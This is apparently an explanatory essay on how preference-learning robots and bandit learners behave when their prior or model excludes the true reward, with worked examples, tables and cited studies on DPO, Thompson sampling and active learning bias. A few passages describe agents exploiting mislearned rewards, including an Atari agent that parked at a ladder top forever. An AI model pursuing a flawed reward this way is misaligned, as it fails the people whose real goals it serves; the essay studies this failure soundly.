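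The prior allowed the correct laptop weight of 1 and excluded only the correct person weight, yet the learner still gets the laptop weight wrong. Each answer favours −1 over +1 by an average of 0.46 nats, so 20 answers typically bring the odds for −1 to about 10,000 to 1. More answers only make the learner more certain. The posterior stays centred near −1, while its standard deviation falls from about 0.23 after 100 answers to about 0.02 after 10,000.

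If half the questions are of each kind, the two effects cancel and the closest laptop weight is 0. Other mixes fall in between:

| Share of questions that trade one clearance against the other | Closest laptop weight | KL divergence from the real answers, in nats per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 75% | −0.47 | 0.08 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 |

The divergence is zero in the top and bottom rows, so the learner predicts the answers perfectly in both, even though its laptop weight is right in one and has the wrong sign in the other. With an equal mix of the two kinds of question, it predicts a 50% chance of choosing the path further from the laptop on every question, but the real figure is 73% on one kind and 27% on the other. The misfit is therefore detectable from the answers only when the questions vary enough.

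In another layout, not shown in the table, the person sits right beside the laptop. Both clearances then rise together, and the closest laptop weight is 3, as it was for demonstrations in that layout. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A variable in the model picks up the effect of a missing one to the extent that the two vary together.

Something similar can happen when developers tune language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on preference pairs without learning a separate reward function, but each setting of the model's parameters implies one. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO finds the reward closest to the true one among those the model can imply, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

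In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter, which can only move the implied rewards of the first and second responses by equal amounts in opposite directions. If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the implied rewards come out at about 1, −1 and 0. The second response, which is the best, then ranks last, and the tuned model earns less true reward on average than the original. If almost all comparisons are between the first and second responses, the second ranks first. Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons with noise that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so neither a shortage of data nor unusual noise causes the misranking.

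### When two rewards tie

Two rewards can be equally close, and the posterior may then never settle. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that allows only means of at least 1 or at most −1 when the true mean is 0. They consider it somewhat artificial, but the cup example has a simple equivalent. Suppose the designers allow only two laptop weights, +1 and −1, and the robot draws its questions at random from an equal mix of the two kinds. Each answer then shifts the log odds between the two weights by exactly 1 nat, with either direction equally likely.

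The log odds therefore follow a random walk. After 100 answers their standard deviation is 10 nats, and a lead of 10 nats means odds of 22,000 to 1. The learner will usually be almost certain of one of the weights, and will sometimes switch to being almost certain of the other. Berk warned of this kind of behaviour, noting that the posterior need not converge to anything when the model is wrong.

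### When the closest reward is good enough

A laptop weight of −1 doesn't reflect what the person wants, but it ranks paths exactly as the true reward does when moving 1 unit nearer the laptop also means moving 1 unit further from the person. Every question that produced the weight had this form. The robot can rank paths wrongly when it faces choices where the two distances don't change together in this way.

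| Choice | True rewards | Regret with a learned laptop weight of +1 | Regret with a learned laptop weight of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units from the laptop and 1 from the person, or 1 and 3 | 5 or 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 units from both, or 1 unit from both | 9 or 3 | 0 | 6 |

The correct laptop weight does worse on the first choice because it leaves out the person. The incorrect weight does much worse on the second, where the robot carries the coffee close to both the laptop and the person for no benefit. Larger distances would increase the regret. If the robot chose a path that touches both over one that stays 10 units from both, the regret would be 30, even though the learner would still predict the answers to its own questions perfectly.

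The closest reward is good enough if the features are related in the same way in the robot's later choices as they were in the questions. It can also be good enough when the model is wrong only about something that doesn't affect the ranking, such as β. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a similar result for regression. They show that, under suitable conditions, a model with bell-shaped errors can still recover the right curve when the real errors have a different distribution.

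Accurate prediction can guarantee good behaviour if the data cover the responses the best policy gives. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) bounds how far a learned policy falls short of the best one, using the average squared error in predicted reward differences on pairs from the data. The bound multiplies this error by a coverage factor, the largest ratio of how often the best policy gives a response to how often the data contain it. If the best policy always gives a response that makes up one in 1,000 of those in the data, the factor is 1,000. If the data never contain that response, the factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

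This bound depends on the learner's errors in reward, which can be large even when it predicts answers very well. Suppose a spill costs the person 20 units and the learner thinks it costs 10. If asked to choose between a spill and no spill, the person will almost always choose no spill, and the learner predicts this with 99.995% confidence. It would take about 22,000 such answers to provide one nat of evidence for the right cost. Now suppose a shortcut saves 1.5 units of effort but carries a 10% risk of a spill. The learner takes the shortcut because it puts the expected cost of the risk at 1 unit, but the true expected cost is 2 units, which is more than the shortcut saves.

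### How a small error in reward can do great harm

A nearly correct reward function does not always lead to nearly correct behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. When one succeeds, the agent reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state.

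Suppose the chance of leaving is 1% per step and the reward at the goal is 1,000. An agent that always moves on spends most of its time waiting, so it averages only about 9.8 per step. An agent that stops in the intermediate state averages −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it is +10 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying there forever scores 10 per step and going round the loop scores 9.9, so an agent that maximises the learned reward stays and earns the worst possible true reward.

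An error of 11 is more than the best policy earns per step, even though it is small next to a reward of 1,000. In general, if the learned reward is never wrong by more than e in any state, maximising it loses at most 2e per step on average. This is reassuring only if e is small compared with what the agent can earn on average, not just compared with the largest reward. The learner also needs to know e for every state the agent might visit, and good predictions on a limited set of questions don't provide that.

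Marklund and colleagues also show how preference learning can produce such an error. People judge a clip of behaviour partly by where it leads. They will usually prefer a step into the intermediate state to another step of waiting, since it leaves the goal one move away. A standard learner assumes they are judging only the rewards within the clip, so with unlimited comparisons of single steps it learns a reward equal to each state's long-run value, up to a constant. In the example with a 1% chance of leaving, this gives 0 for the common state, about 979 for the intermediate state and about 990 for the goal. This reward predicts people's answers perfectly, but an agent that maximises it stays in the intermediate state forever.

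The prior may well include the true reward in this case. The learner lacks the right hypothesis about how people answer, so the closest combination of reward and answering rule it can represent has the wrong reward.

Potential shaping can reward progress towards a goal without harm because it rewards only changes in potential. The learned reward here lacks that safeguard, since the agent receives it again at every step it stays where it is.

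Marklund and colleagues point to some evidence of this outside the three-state example, from a 2018 experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

It is less clear how common such failures are. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem about slight errors only for the three-state example. They expect the problem when the agent can't visit high-reward states often and can easily remain in states that give little reward but look promising. A robot that delivers one cup of coffee and then stops would have little opportunity to remain in such states, but one that keeps working without a fixed end point might.

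## How many answers does it take to recover from a very small prior probability?

A learner can recover if its prior gives the true reward a probability of one in a million, but not if that probability is zero. Recovery may not take many answers, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds against the true reward, as long as the answers bear on what the prior got wrong. It can take far longer if the learner sees only the results of its own actions, and it may be impossible if the learner deletes hypotheses.

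### A rule of thumb

Suppose the prior gives the true reward a probability of p and a single rival the rest. When p is small, the odds against the true reward start at about 1/p to 1, so it is behind by ln(1/p) nats. Each answer reduces this deficit by D nats on average, where D is the KL divergence between the answers the true reward predicts and those the rival predicts. The two rewards therefore reach even odds after about

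n = ln(1/p) / D

answers. In the cup example, let the rival have the correct laptop weight but ignore the person. When two paths differ only by 1 unit of distance from the person, an answer is worth about 0.33 nats, as before. A prior probability of 0.001 is a deficit of 6.9 nats, which takes about 21 answers to make up. One in a million is a deficit of 13.8 nats, which takes about 42. Getting from even odds to 99% takes another 14.

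The actual number of answers needed depends on luck. A slip, in which the person picks the nearer path, cancels about two and a half good answers. After 21 answers, the standard deviation of the log odds is about 3 nats, so the odds could easily be 20 to 1 in either direction.

The questions matter more than the prior. The table shows what happens when the two paths differ by less.

| Extra distance from the person | Chance of picking the further path under the true reward | Nats per answer | Answers needed from 0.001 | Answers needed from one in a million |
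|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 88% | 0.33 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.5 units | 73% | 0.11 | 62 | 125 |
| 0.1 units | 55% | 0.005 | 1,400 | 2,800 |

Making the prior probability a thousand times smaller only doubles the number of answers needed, while making the difference in reward between the paths ten times smaller multiplies it by more than 60. When the person is close to indifferent, the evidence per answer is about an eighth of the square of the difference in reward, so halving the difference quadruples the number of answers. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but the passenger can hardly tell the options apart, so the answer provides almost no information.

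A real prior contains many rivals, and the true reward has to overtake the one that best predicts the answers. Suppose every rival gives no weight to distance from the person but can give any weight to laptop clearance. If half the questions vary only laptop clearance and half trade it against distance from the person, the best rival predicts worse than the true reward by 0.11 nats per answer, so a true reward with a prior probability of 0.001 needs about 62 answers to overtake it. If every question is a trade-off, the best rival predicts the answers as well as the true reward does, so D is zero and the true reward never overtakes it, even with a positive prior probability.

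### What demonstrations cost and save

The same calculation gives the price of a misleading demonstration. If a demonstration counts one nat against the true reward, it takes about three answers worth 0.33 nats each to undo it. Ten such demonstrations take about 30 answers. If the learner is wrong about the person's options and each demonstration counts three nats against the true reward, ten of them take about 92. (Giving demonstrations less weight would reduce these costs.)

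At 0.33 nats each, the 15 answers in DemPref's user study would total about 4.9 nats, enough to raise a true reward with a prior probability of 1 in 140 to even odds. If the prior probability were one in a million, the odds after 15 answers would still be about 7,000 to 1 against the true reward.

Good demonstrations reduce the number of answers needed at the same rate, and DemPref's simulations show that the reduction can be large. Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on three simulated tasks: driving down a highway (Driver), landing a spacecraft on a pad (Lander) and reaching for a goal with a robot arm (Fetch). They chose the true weights by hand and used a planning program to produce demonstrations that maximised the true reward. The learner started with zero, one or three demonstrations and then asked a simulated person questions. The researchers ran each condition eight times and measured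 the average cosine similarity between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

| Task | Answers needed without a demonstration to match one demonstration plus 10 answers | Effect of three demonstrations instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 30 | Faster, but only for the first 10 answers |
| Lander | 35 | Faster |
| Fetch | 20 | Slower, but still faster than none |

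One demonstration therefore saved between 10 and 25 answers. (The figures of 30 and 35 are odd, since the paper describes runs of 25 questions. They may come from longer runs or from extrapolation.)

Palan and colleagues attribute the slower learning on Fetch to poor demonstrations that pulled the prior away from the true reward. This fits the rule of thumb, since three poor demonstrations lower the true reward's prior probability more than one does, and recovering from a lower prior takes more answers. Palan and colleagues conclude that one demonstration is the reliable choice, and they used one in the rest of their experiments.

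However, the simulated demonstrator was trying to maximise the true reward and had no blind spots. The experiment therefore covers somewhat poor demonstrations, but not those of a person who consistently neglects something they care about. In that case, even the first demonstration could increase the total number of answers needed.

They also compared how well ordinary questions and Iterated Correction, the variant in which the person ranks two new paths alongside the best one so far, recover from a single bad demonstration. They generated 100 demonstrations for Driver and Lander and started the learner with either the best or the worst of them. After the worst demonstration, the learner needed about 20 answers to ordinary questions on Lander, and far more than 25 on Driver, to match 10 answers with Iterated Correction. After the best demonstration, it needed about 15 on Lander and 20 on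 Driver.

Part of this advantage comes from the format. Three paths can be ranked in six ways, so a ranking can carry up to 2.6 bits instead of one. But Iterated Correction helped more when the demonstration was bad, which the format alone doesn't obviously explain. Palan and colleagues suggest that it is easier to generate paths that improve on a bad demonstration than on a good one.

### When the learner sees only the results of its own actions

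The logarithmic rule depends on every answer being informative. That condition can fail when a learner gets evidence only from its own actions, because it may rarely take the action that would prove it wrong.

The standard setting for studying this is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. A popular strategy is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. At each step, the learner draws one hypothesis at random from its current distribution and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It therefore takes each action with the probability it currently assigns to that action being best.

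Sellke and Valiant (2026) prove in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* that, when the prior is right and the actions are independent under it, Thompson sampling picks a suboptimal action at most twice as often, on average, as any other strategy. The average is over problems drawn from the prior, so a problem with a prior probability of 0.001 hardly affects it. The guarantee could therefore hold even if Thompson sampling did badly on that problem.

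Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analyze how badly Thompson sampling can perform when the true hypothesis has a small prior probability. Their example has two actions and two hypotheses. Action A pays off slightly more than half the time under the true hypothesis, say 55%, and 45% of the time under the rival. Action B pays off 50% of the time under both, so trying it reveals nothing about which hypothesis is true.

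Each try of A provides about 0.02 nats of evidence. If the learner tried A every time, it would take about 340 tries to bring the true hypothesis from 0.001 to even odds. But under Thompson sampling, the learner tries A only when it draws the true hypothesis, which at first is once in 1,000 steps. At that rate, one nat takes about 50,000 steps. Recovery speeds up as the true hypothesis becomes more probable, but it still typically takes tens of thousands of steps, and the learner chooses the worse action in nearly all of them.

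How much reward the learner loses depends on Δ, A's advantage over B, which is 0.05 in the example. If Δ is large, the learner recovers quickly. If Δ is tiny, the learner may never recover, but it loses little with each mistake. The total loss is greatest for some Δ in between. Each try of A provides about 8Δ² nats, so recovery takes roughly 1/(8pΔ²) steps and the learner loses 1/(8pΔ) in total. If it fails to recover within T steps, it loses about ΔT. The two losses are equal when Δ is 1/√(8pT), the value Liu and Li use in their proof, and the regret is then proportional to √(T/p).

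They prove that regret can be this high and that, with two actions and two hypotheses, it can't be higher by more than a constant factor, as long as no single observation can shift the odds too far. The constants in the two proofs differ greatly, so the result shows how regret scales but doesn't predict its size. In their simulations, with Δ at 0.05 and 10,000 steps, regret grew roughly in proportion to √(1/p) as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. It grew similarly with five hypotheses.

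If the learner runs for at least a million steps, lowering p from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by about 32. In the cup example, the same change only doubled the number of answers.

A small probability isn't always this harmful. Liu and Li point out that Thompson sampling can still do well with a uniform prior over a very fine grid of hypotheses, even though each has a tiny probability, because evidence for one hypothesis can also support its neighbours. Similarly, the learner doesn't need a prior that puts much probability on the exact reward weights (1, 2), only on the region around them. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports that average regret per step kept falling in simulations with four families of prior, but the simulations varied the shape of the prior, which is a milder test than making the truth extremely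 improbable.

One step in Liu and Li's proof also applies to preference learning. If the learner's model of the answers is correct, the inverse of the true hypothesis's probability stays constant on average. In the cup example, a good answer multiplies the odds of the rival by 0.57 and a slip multiplies them by 4.2. These factors average exactly 1 when weighted by how often each kind of answer occurs. Because the average stays constant, the true reward's probability has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value, so bad luck alone is unlikely to make a small prior probability much smaller.

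### When the prior is slightly wrong about a population

Liu and Li's result is about a single problem with a fixed truth. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that faces many problems drawn from a true distribution, such as a news website that recommends articles to a series of new users. The learner's prior is a total-variation distance of ε from that distribution, which means ε is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event.

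They prove that Thompson sampling earns at most 2H²εB less total reward per problem with the wrong prior than with the right one, where H is the number of steps and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. H is squared because the wrong prior changes what happens with probability at most 2Hε, and when it does, the learner can lose up to B on each of the H steps.

For example, with ε at 0.001 and B at 1, a learner with 10 steps loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. With 1,000 steps, the bound is 2,000, which is uninformative because the learner can lose at most 1,000. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor in the worst case, which involves far more actions than steps and a very small ε.

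This is reassuring when a robot serves many people briefly and its prior is nearly right about them as a group. It offers little reassurance for a person whose reward the prior nearly excludes. That person's "true distribution" puts all its probability on one reward, so ε is 1 − p, which is almost 1.

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, prove a bound that is more useful over long runs. The penalty per step depends on the KL divergence of the true distribution from the learner's prior and doesn't grow with the number of steps. It may not shrink either, because a learner that has stopped trying an action collects no data that could correct its estimate of that action. If the prior gives zero probability to something that happens, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. How Thompson sampling behaves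 when the prior excludes the truth is still "poorly understood", according to *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026).

These regret bounds don't carry over directly to a robot learning what someone wants, because the learners in all these results observe rewards, while the robot observes only the person's answers. But the robot has the advantage that it can ask about two paths without taking either. Even if it is almost certain that the person doesn't mind hot coffee passing close by, it can ask and get a full 0.33 nats from the answer. Whether it asks depends on how it chooses its questions, and that method can create its own feedback loop if the true reward is missing.

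### When one false answer deletes the truth

Some learners keep a set of possible reward functions instead of probabilities, and delete every function that disagrees with an answer. This is efficient if the person never makes a mistake. But a single false answer deletes the true reward, and the learner never adds deleted functions back. The answers can therefore cause exact exclusion even when the prior included the true reward.

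In the cup example, the person picks the path they prefer 88% of the time. The chance of 21 answers without a slip is about 7%, so a learner of this kind would delete the true reward about 93% of the time. The Bayesian learner needs about 21 answers, including slips, to raise the probability of the true reward from 0.001 to 0.5.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*. Their learner collects answers in batches and assumes that at most a certain share of each batch is false. It keeps every reward function that agrees with at least the remaining share. For example, if it allows for one false answer in a batch of three, it keeps the reward functions that agree with at least two. A single false answer therefore can't rule out the true reward, which still agrees with the other two. Xie and colleagues prove that the learner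 never discards the true reward if no batch contains more false answers than it allows for.

They tested the method on simulated control tasks with neural networks as reward functions, using batches of 10 answers and flipping some of them at random. The baseline was a standard method that fits a reward to all the answers using the Bradley-Terry model. The table gives the average true reward over five runs and, for comparison, the score of a planner that knows the true reward.

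| Task | Planner with the true reward | Baseline, no false answers | Batch cutting, no false answers | Baseline, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 149 | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
| Walking | 473 | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
| Standing up as a humanoid | 210 | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

Batch cutting roughly matched or beat the baseline when all the answers were true, and did much better when 30% were false. But Xie and colleagues set the allowance for false answers to the actual error rate, which nobody would know in practice. When they varied the allowance on the walking task with 20% false answers, allowing for none hurt performance considerably, while allowing for 30% made little difference. They expect larger allowances to generally require more questions, because each batch rules out less.

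A learner that matches its allowance to the average error rate can still eliminate the true reward. Suppose each answer has an independent 20% chance of being false and the learner allows for two false answers in every batch of 10. About 32% of batches will contain three or more, so the true reward has only a 14% chance of surviving five batches. Allowing for five false answers per batch would raise this to about 97%, but the learner would need to ask more questions. No allowance helps if the true reward was never in the set. Xie and colleagues start with every reward function their neural network can represent, but a learner that started from a set narrowed by misleading demonstrations could have lost the true reward before asking anything.

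## What changes when the learner chooses its own questions?

People have limited patience for answering questions, so a robot picks the ones it expects to be most useful given its current beliefs about the reward. If those beliefs exclude the true reward, the robot judges the questions that would expose the mistake to be useless.

### Why the right question looks worthless

The 2020 version of DemPref can pick questions by expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward, on average. Bıyık and colleagues write it as a difference:

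information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known

Both terms are entropies. For a question with two options, the entropy is 0 nats if the answer is certain and 0.69 nats if both answers are equally likely. The best questions are therefore ones where the robot can't predict the answer but the person can choose easily.

Suppose the cup prior allows any laptop weight from −10 to 10 with equal probability, and each question varies one of the two clearances by 1 unit. At first the robot has no idea whether the person wants more laptop clearance, so its uncertainty about the answer to a laptop question is 0.69 nats. For most of the allowed weights, the answer is nearly certain, so knowing the weight would reduce this uncertainty to 0.16 nats on average. The robot can therefore expect to gain 0.53 nats of information about the weight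 by asking the question.

For the question about distance from the person, every allowed reward gives that distance a weight of 0 and so predicts each answer with probability 0.5. Both terms are therefore 0.69, and the gain is exactly zero. A choice between two identical paths would have the same gain, so the robot never asks the question.

Nearly excluding the true reward is only slightly better than excluding it completely. If the robot assigns the true reward a probability of 0.001, it values the question at about 0.0003 nats, which is roughly that probability times the 0.33 nats the answer would provide if that reward were right. The robot therefore undervalues the question by a factor of 1,000.

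The learner will eventually ask that question, because its other questions become less informative as it learns. After n answers about the laptop, another adds about 1/(2n) nats of information. That falls below 0.0003 after about 1,500 answers. With a prior probability of one in a million, this takes about 1.5 million answers.

Real paths usually differ in several ways, so a question about the laptop may also provide some evidence about the person. But under exact exclusion the robot ignores distance from the person when it picks its questions, so whether a question trades clearance from the laptop against clearance from the person depends on the layout of the room. As the earlier examples showed, that trade-off can determine whether the robot learns a laptop weight of +1 or −1.

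An older selection rule, volume removal, would have rated the question about the person very highly. It favors questions where the robot considers both answers equally likely, regardless of how hard the person finds the choice. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical paths gets the highest possible score under this rule. They consider this a serious flaw, and it is one, but a question whose answers are equally likely under every allowed reward gets the same score. Volume removal could therefore happen to ask about the excluded feature, though it could just as easily waste the person's time.

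In Bıyık and colleagues' tests, a learner that chose questions by information gain learned faster than one that used volume removal on all four simulated tasks, and participants in the user studies found its questions easier. The simulated people all had rewards that the learner's model could represent, so the tests don't show what happens when the prior excludes the true reward.

### Demonstrations first, and when to stop

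DemPref's theorem that demonstrations should come before questions uses the same measure of information. The proof relies on the fact that a given set of demonstrations and answers leads to the same posterior in any order, so the order matters only because it affects which questions the robot picks. The total expected information is what the demonstrations provide plus what the answers add. A robot that has already seen the demonstrations can pick questions that complement them, so its answers should add at least as much as answers to questions picked before seeing them.

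This argument holds for a single question. It is not guaranteed to hold for a series, because DemPref picks each question without planning ahead, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee for information gain. In principle, a series picked before the demonstrations could turn out better. In their simulations, with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first had a small but consistent advantage. That demonstration was the best path available under the true reward, so it was never misleading.

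The more important limitation is that the theorem measures information by what the learner's own model expects to gain. Suppose that before any demonstrations, the robot thinks person weights of 0 and 2 are equally likely. It then expects to gain about 0.09 nats from the question about the person. If careless demonstrations lower the probability of 2 to 0.001, the expected gain drops to 0.0003 nats. The robot probably won't ask the question after watching the demonstrations, though it might well have asked it before.

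DemPref's stopping rule has the same weakness. The rule gives each question a penalty, based for example on the person's time, and the robot stops asking when even the best question's penalty exceeds the value of the information it should provide. The proof that no further questions are worth asking relies on answers overlapping in what they reveal. Because of this overlap, a series of questions is worth no more than the sum of what each would be worth if asked now, so if the best single question isn't worth its penalty, no series is either.

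With a penalty of 0.01 nats per question, the robot in the cup example stops after about 50 answers about the laptop. It would ask about the person only if it gave the true reward a probability of at least 3%. At a probability of 0.1%, it stops without asking, even though the answer would provide 0.33 nats under the true reward, 33 times the penalty.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule with a cost that favours questions in which one feature differs much more than the others, because people may find these easier to interpret. The rule ended the questioning close to the best moment in all four simulated tasks. In the cup example, though, this kind of cost would remove some of the incidental evidence about the person that comes from varying several features at once.

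### Acting when every model is wrong

A learner that gathers evidence by acting also decides what data it sees. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* analyzes how Thompson sampling behaves when none of the learner's models is true. Thompson sampling draws a model at random from the learner's current beliefs and acts on it. The simplest case has two actions, A and B, and two models. Suppose model 1 predicts an average reward of 1 from A and −1 from B, and model 2 predicts the reverse.

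What happens next depends on which model each action's results support. The table uses the paper's simulation settings, where rewards have a standard deviation of 1 around their true average.

| Regime | True average reward of A and B | Evidence for model 1 from each try of A, in nats | Evidence for model 1 from each try of B, in nats | Long-run belief | Long-run regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
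| Self-confirming | 0.6 and 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.4 | Certain of one model | 0 or 0.4 |
| Uniform dominance | 0.7 and −0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Certain of model 1 | 0 |
| Self-defeating | −0.2 and −0.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 | Never settles | 0.1 |

In the self-confirming regime, the action that looks best under each model produces results that support that model. B's actual reward is 0.2, which is closer to model 2's prediction of 1 than to model 1's prediction of −1. A learner that leans towards model 2 therefore mostly tries B and becomes surer of model 2. Chance early results determine which model the learner settles on. If it settles on model 2, it loses 0.4 at every step and never discovers the loss.

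Under uniform dominance, one model predicts better whichever action the learner takes, so the learner always settles on that model. This is harmless in the table because model 1 also ranks the better action first, but a model can predict better and still rank the actions wrongly. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 1 from A and 0 from B, the other predicts −3 and −2, and the true averages are 1 and 2. The first model is closer to the truth on both actions, so the learner becomes certain of it, takes A forever, and averages 1 less per step than it would by taking B.

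In the self-defeating regime, taking the action a model recommends produces evidence against that model. The paper gives the example of a firm that underestimates how strongly its customers react to prices. When the firm sets a high price, it sells less than it expected, which makes the low price look better. When it switches to the low price, it sells more than it expected, which makes the high price look better, so it can keep switching forever. In the table, the evidence balances when the learner takes A 75% of the time, because 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.25 × 1.2. The other 25% of the time it takes the worse action, which earns 0.4 less, so it loses an average of 0.1 per step.

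This kind of endless switching probably becomes rarer with more models. If the evidence points in random directions, the chance that the evidence can balance across all m models is 2^(1−m), or about 1 in 500 for ten models. The learner then tends to discard models until it is left with either one model or a small group across which the evidence can balance.

Preference queries can produce similar loops. Suppose the cup robot allows only laptop weights of +1 and −1. As before, answers to questions that vary only laptop clearance support +1, and answers to questions that trade it against distance from the person support −1. If the robot asked mostly the first kind when it believed +1 and mostly the second when it believed −1, the answers would reinforce whichever belief it held. If it did the opposite, it would keep switching between the two weights.

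### Active learning bias

Even without a loop, carefully chosen questions can produce a worse model than random ones, a problem statisticians call active learning bias. Suppose a learner fits a straight line to data that follow the curve y = x², for x between 0 and 1. The most informative places to measure for fitting a straight line are the two ends. Measuring there gives the line y = x, which fits both ends perfectly and misses every point in between. Measuring at random points gives a line 1/6 lower, with a sixth of the average squared error.

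*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) found this effect in simulated preference learning. The learner asked simulated people whether they would accept gambles with some chance of winning money and some chance of losing it. It assumed that people weigh gains and losses by their probabilities, with a single unknown parameter for how the value of money grows with the amount. In the main test, the simulated people also distorted the probabilities and gave losses up to twice as much weight as gains. No setting of the learner's parameter could represent such a person, so its prior gave the person's true preferences zero probability.

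Sloman and colleagues had a learner pick 100 questions from a set of 200 gambles, either by information gain or at random, and repeated this 1,000 times. They measured how well it predicted choices across all 200. When the learner's model was right, both methods ended up about equally accurate, but information gain reached that accuracy faster. When the model was wrong, information gain led to systematically worse predictions than random selection. The gap was generally larger for people whom the model fitted worse.

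One remedy Sloman and colleagues suggest is to assume that people's answers are noisier than they seem. This reduced the bias for gambles. In a similar test where the learner fitted lines to curved data, assuming ten times as much noise eliminated the bias. But the bias also disappeared when they kept the original measurement points and changed only the assumed noise. The remedy therefore works mainly by making the predictions less confident, and the fitted line may be no better. A robot that acts on its best estimate of the weights might gain little.

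They also suggest testing the model for misspecification, using more flexible models, and adding some exploratory questions. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) builds protection against misspecification into the rule for selecting questions. It splits a learner's prediction error into the error of the best model it could have learned, the extra error from learning on limited data, and a term for how the two interact. When both errors point in the same direction, the interaction increases the total error.

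The first rule, R-I, multiplies information gain by a factor that favours questions resembling the cases the learner will face later. The second, R-IDeA, adds another factor that favours questions where the two errors currently add to each other, since the answers should shrink the second error. The learner can't measure these errors directly, so it trains a second model that fits the same data but makes different predictions from the first, and looks for questions where the two models differ most.

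Tang and colleagues compared these rules with plain information gain and random selection on three simulated problems, which were fitting a line to a curve, locating sources of sound, and timing blood samples to track a drug. When the model was wrong, R-IDeA had the lowest error on all three. On the last two, however, its questions resembled later cases the least of the four methods, so error depends on more than that resemblance, even though the theory gives it a large role. None of the three problems involves human preferences, and choosing good settings for the new rules is still an open problem.

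### Are random questions worth asking?

A simpler safeguard is to pick some questions at random from the situations the robot will face. Tang and colleagues' bound on prediction error grows with the largest ratio of how common a situation is in use to how common it is in training. That ratio may have no limit if the robot picks every question by information gain, but it can't exceed 5 if the robot picks a fifth of them at random.

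Suppose again that the true reward in the cup example has a probability of 0.001. The robot picks one question in five at random, and half of those vary distance from the person by 1 unit, so one question in ten provides 0.33 nats of evidence for the true reward. After about 90 questions, the true reward's probability has typically risen to nearly 2%. The question about the person then ranks above another one about the laptop on information gain, so the robot starts choosing it. The true reward reaches even odds after about 100 questions in total. Without random questions, the robot would have asked about the laptop 1,500 times first.

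With random questions mixed in, the robot needs only 25% more questions overall to ask as many chosen ones as before. If its model is right, the random questions mostly just slow it down a little.

Random questions help much less when the robot can ask only a few. With 15 questions, as in DemPref's user study, three would be random, and one or two of those would concern the person. They would provide about 0.5 nats, but the true reward needs 6.9 to reach even odds. A robot with some idea of what the person neglected could ask about that instead and learn much more from the same number of questions.

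Random steps also don't reliably break a self-confirming loop. In the table's example, a learner stuck on model 2 starts to recover only if it tries A more than a quarter of the time. If its random steps are split evenly between A and B, more than half of its steps must be random.

Under exact exclusion, random questions can't recover the true reward, but they can make the result less harmful. In the earlier example where every question was a trade-off, adding an equal number of questions about the laptop alone moves the learned laptop weight from −1 to 0, so the robot no longer prefers to carry coffee close to the laptop. Someone can also check the robot's predictions against people's answers to random questions about the person. The robot predicted that people would pick the further path 50% of the time, but they picked it 88% of the time.

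## How can a learner notice the exclusion and let the missing reward back in?

A gap as large as the one between 50% and 88% is good evidence that the robot's set of rewards is wrong, but Bayes' rule only compares the rewards in the set with each other. To notice the exclusion, the learner needs a separate check of whether any of its rewards explains the person's behaviour well. The missing reward can then return only if the prior or the list of features changes.

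### A push in an odd direction

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies robots that learn when people push them. In the main example, a robot's arm moves too close to a person, who pushes it away. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. The push happens to lower the arm slightly, so an ordinary learner infers that the person wants it closer to the table, and the arm moves lower for the rest of the task.

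The direction of the push is a clue that this conclusion is wrong. Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed down, but this person pushed mostly sideways. Bobu and colleagues use the wasted effort to estimate β, the constant for how carefully the person acts:

β = k / (2 × [effort of the actual push − effort of the easiest push with the same effect])

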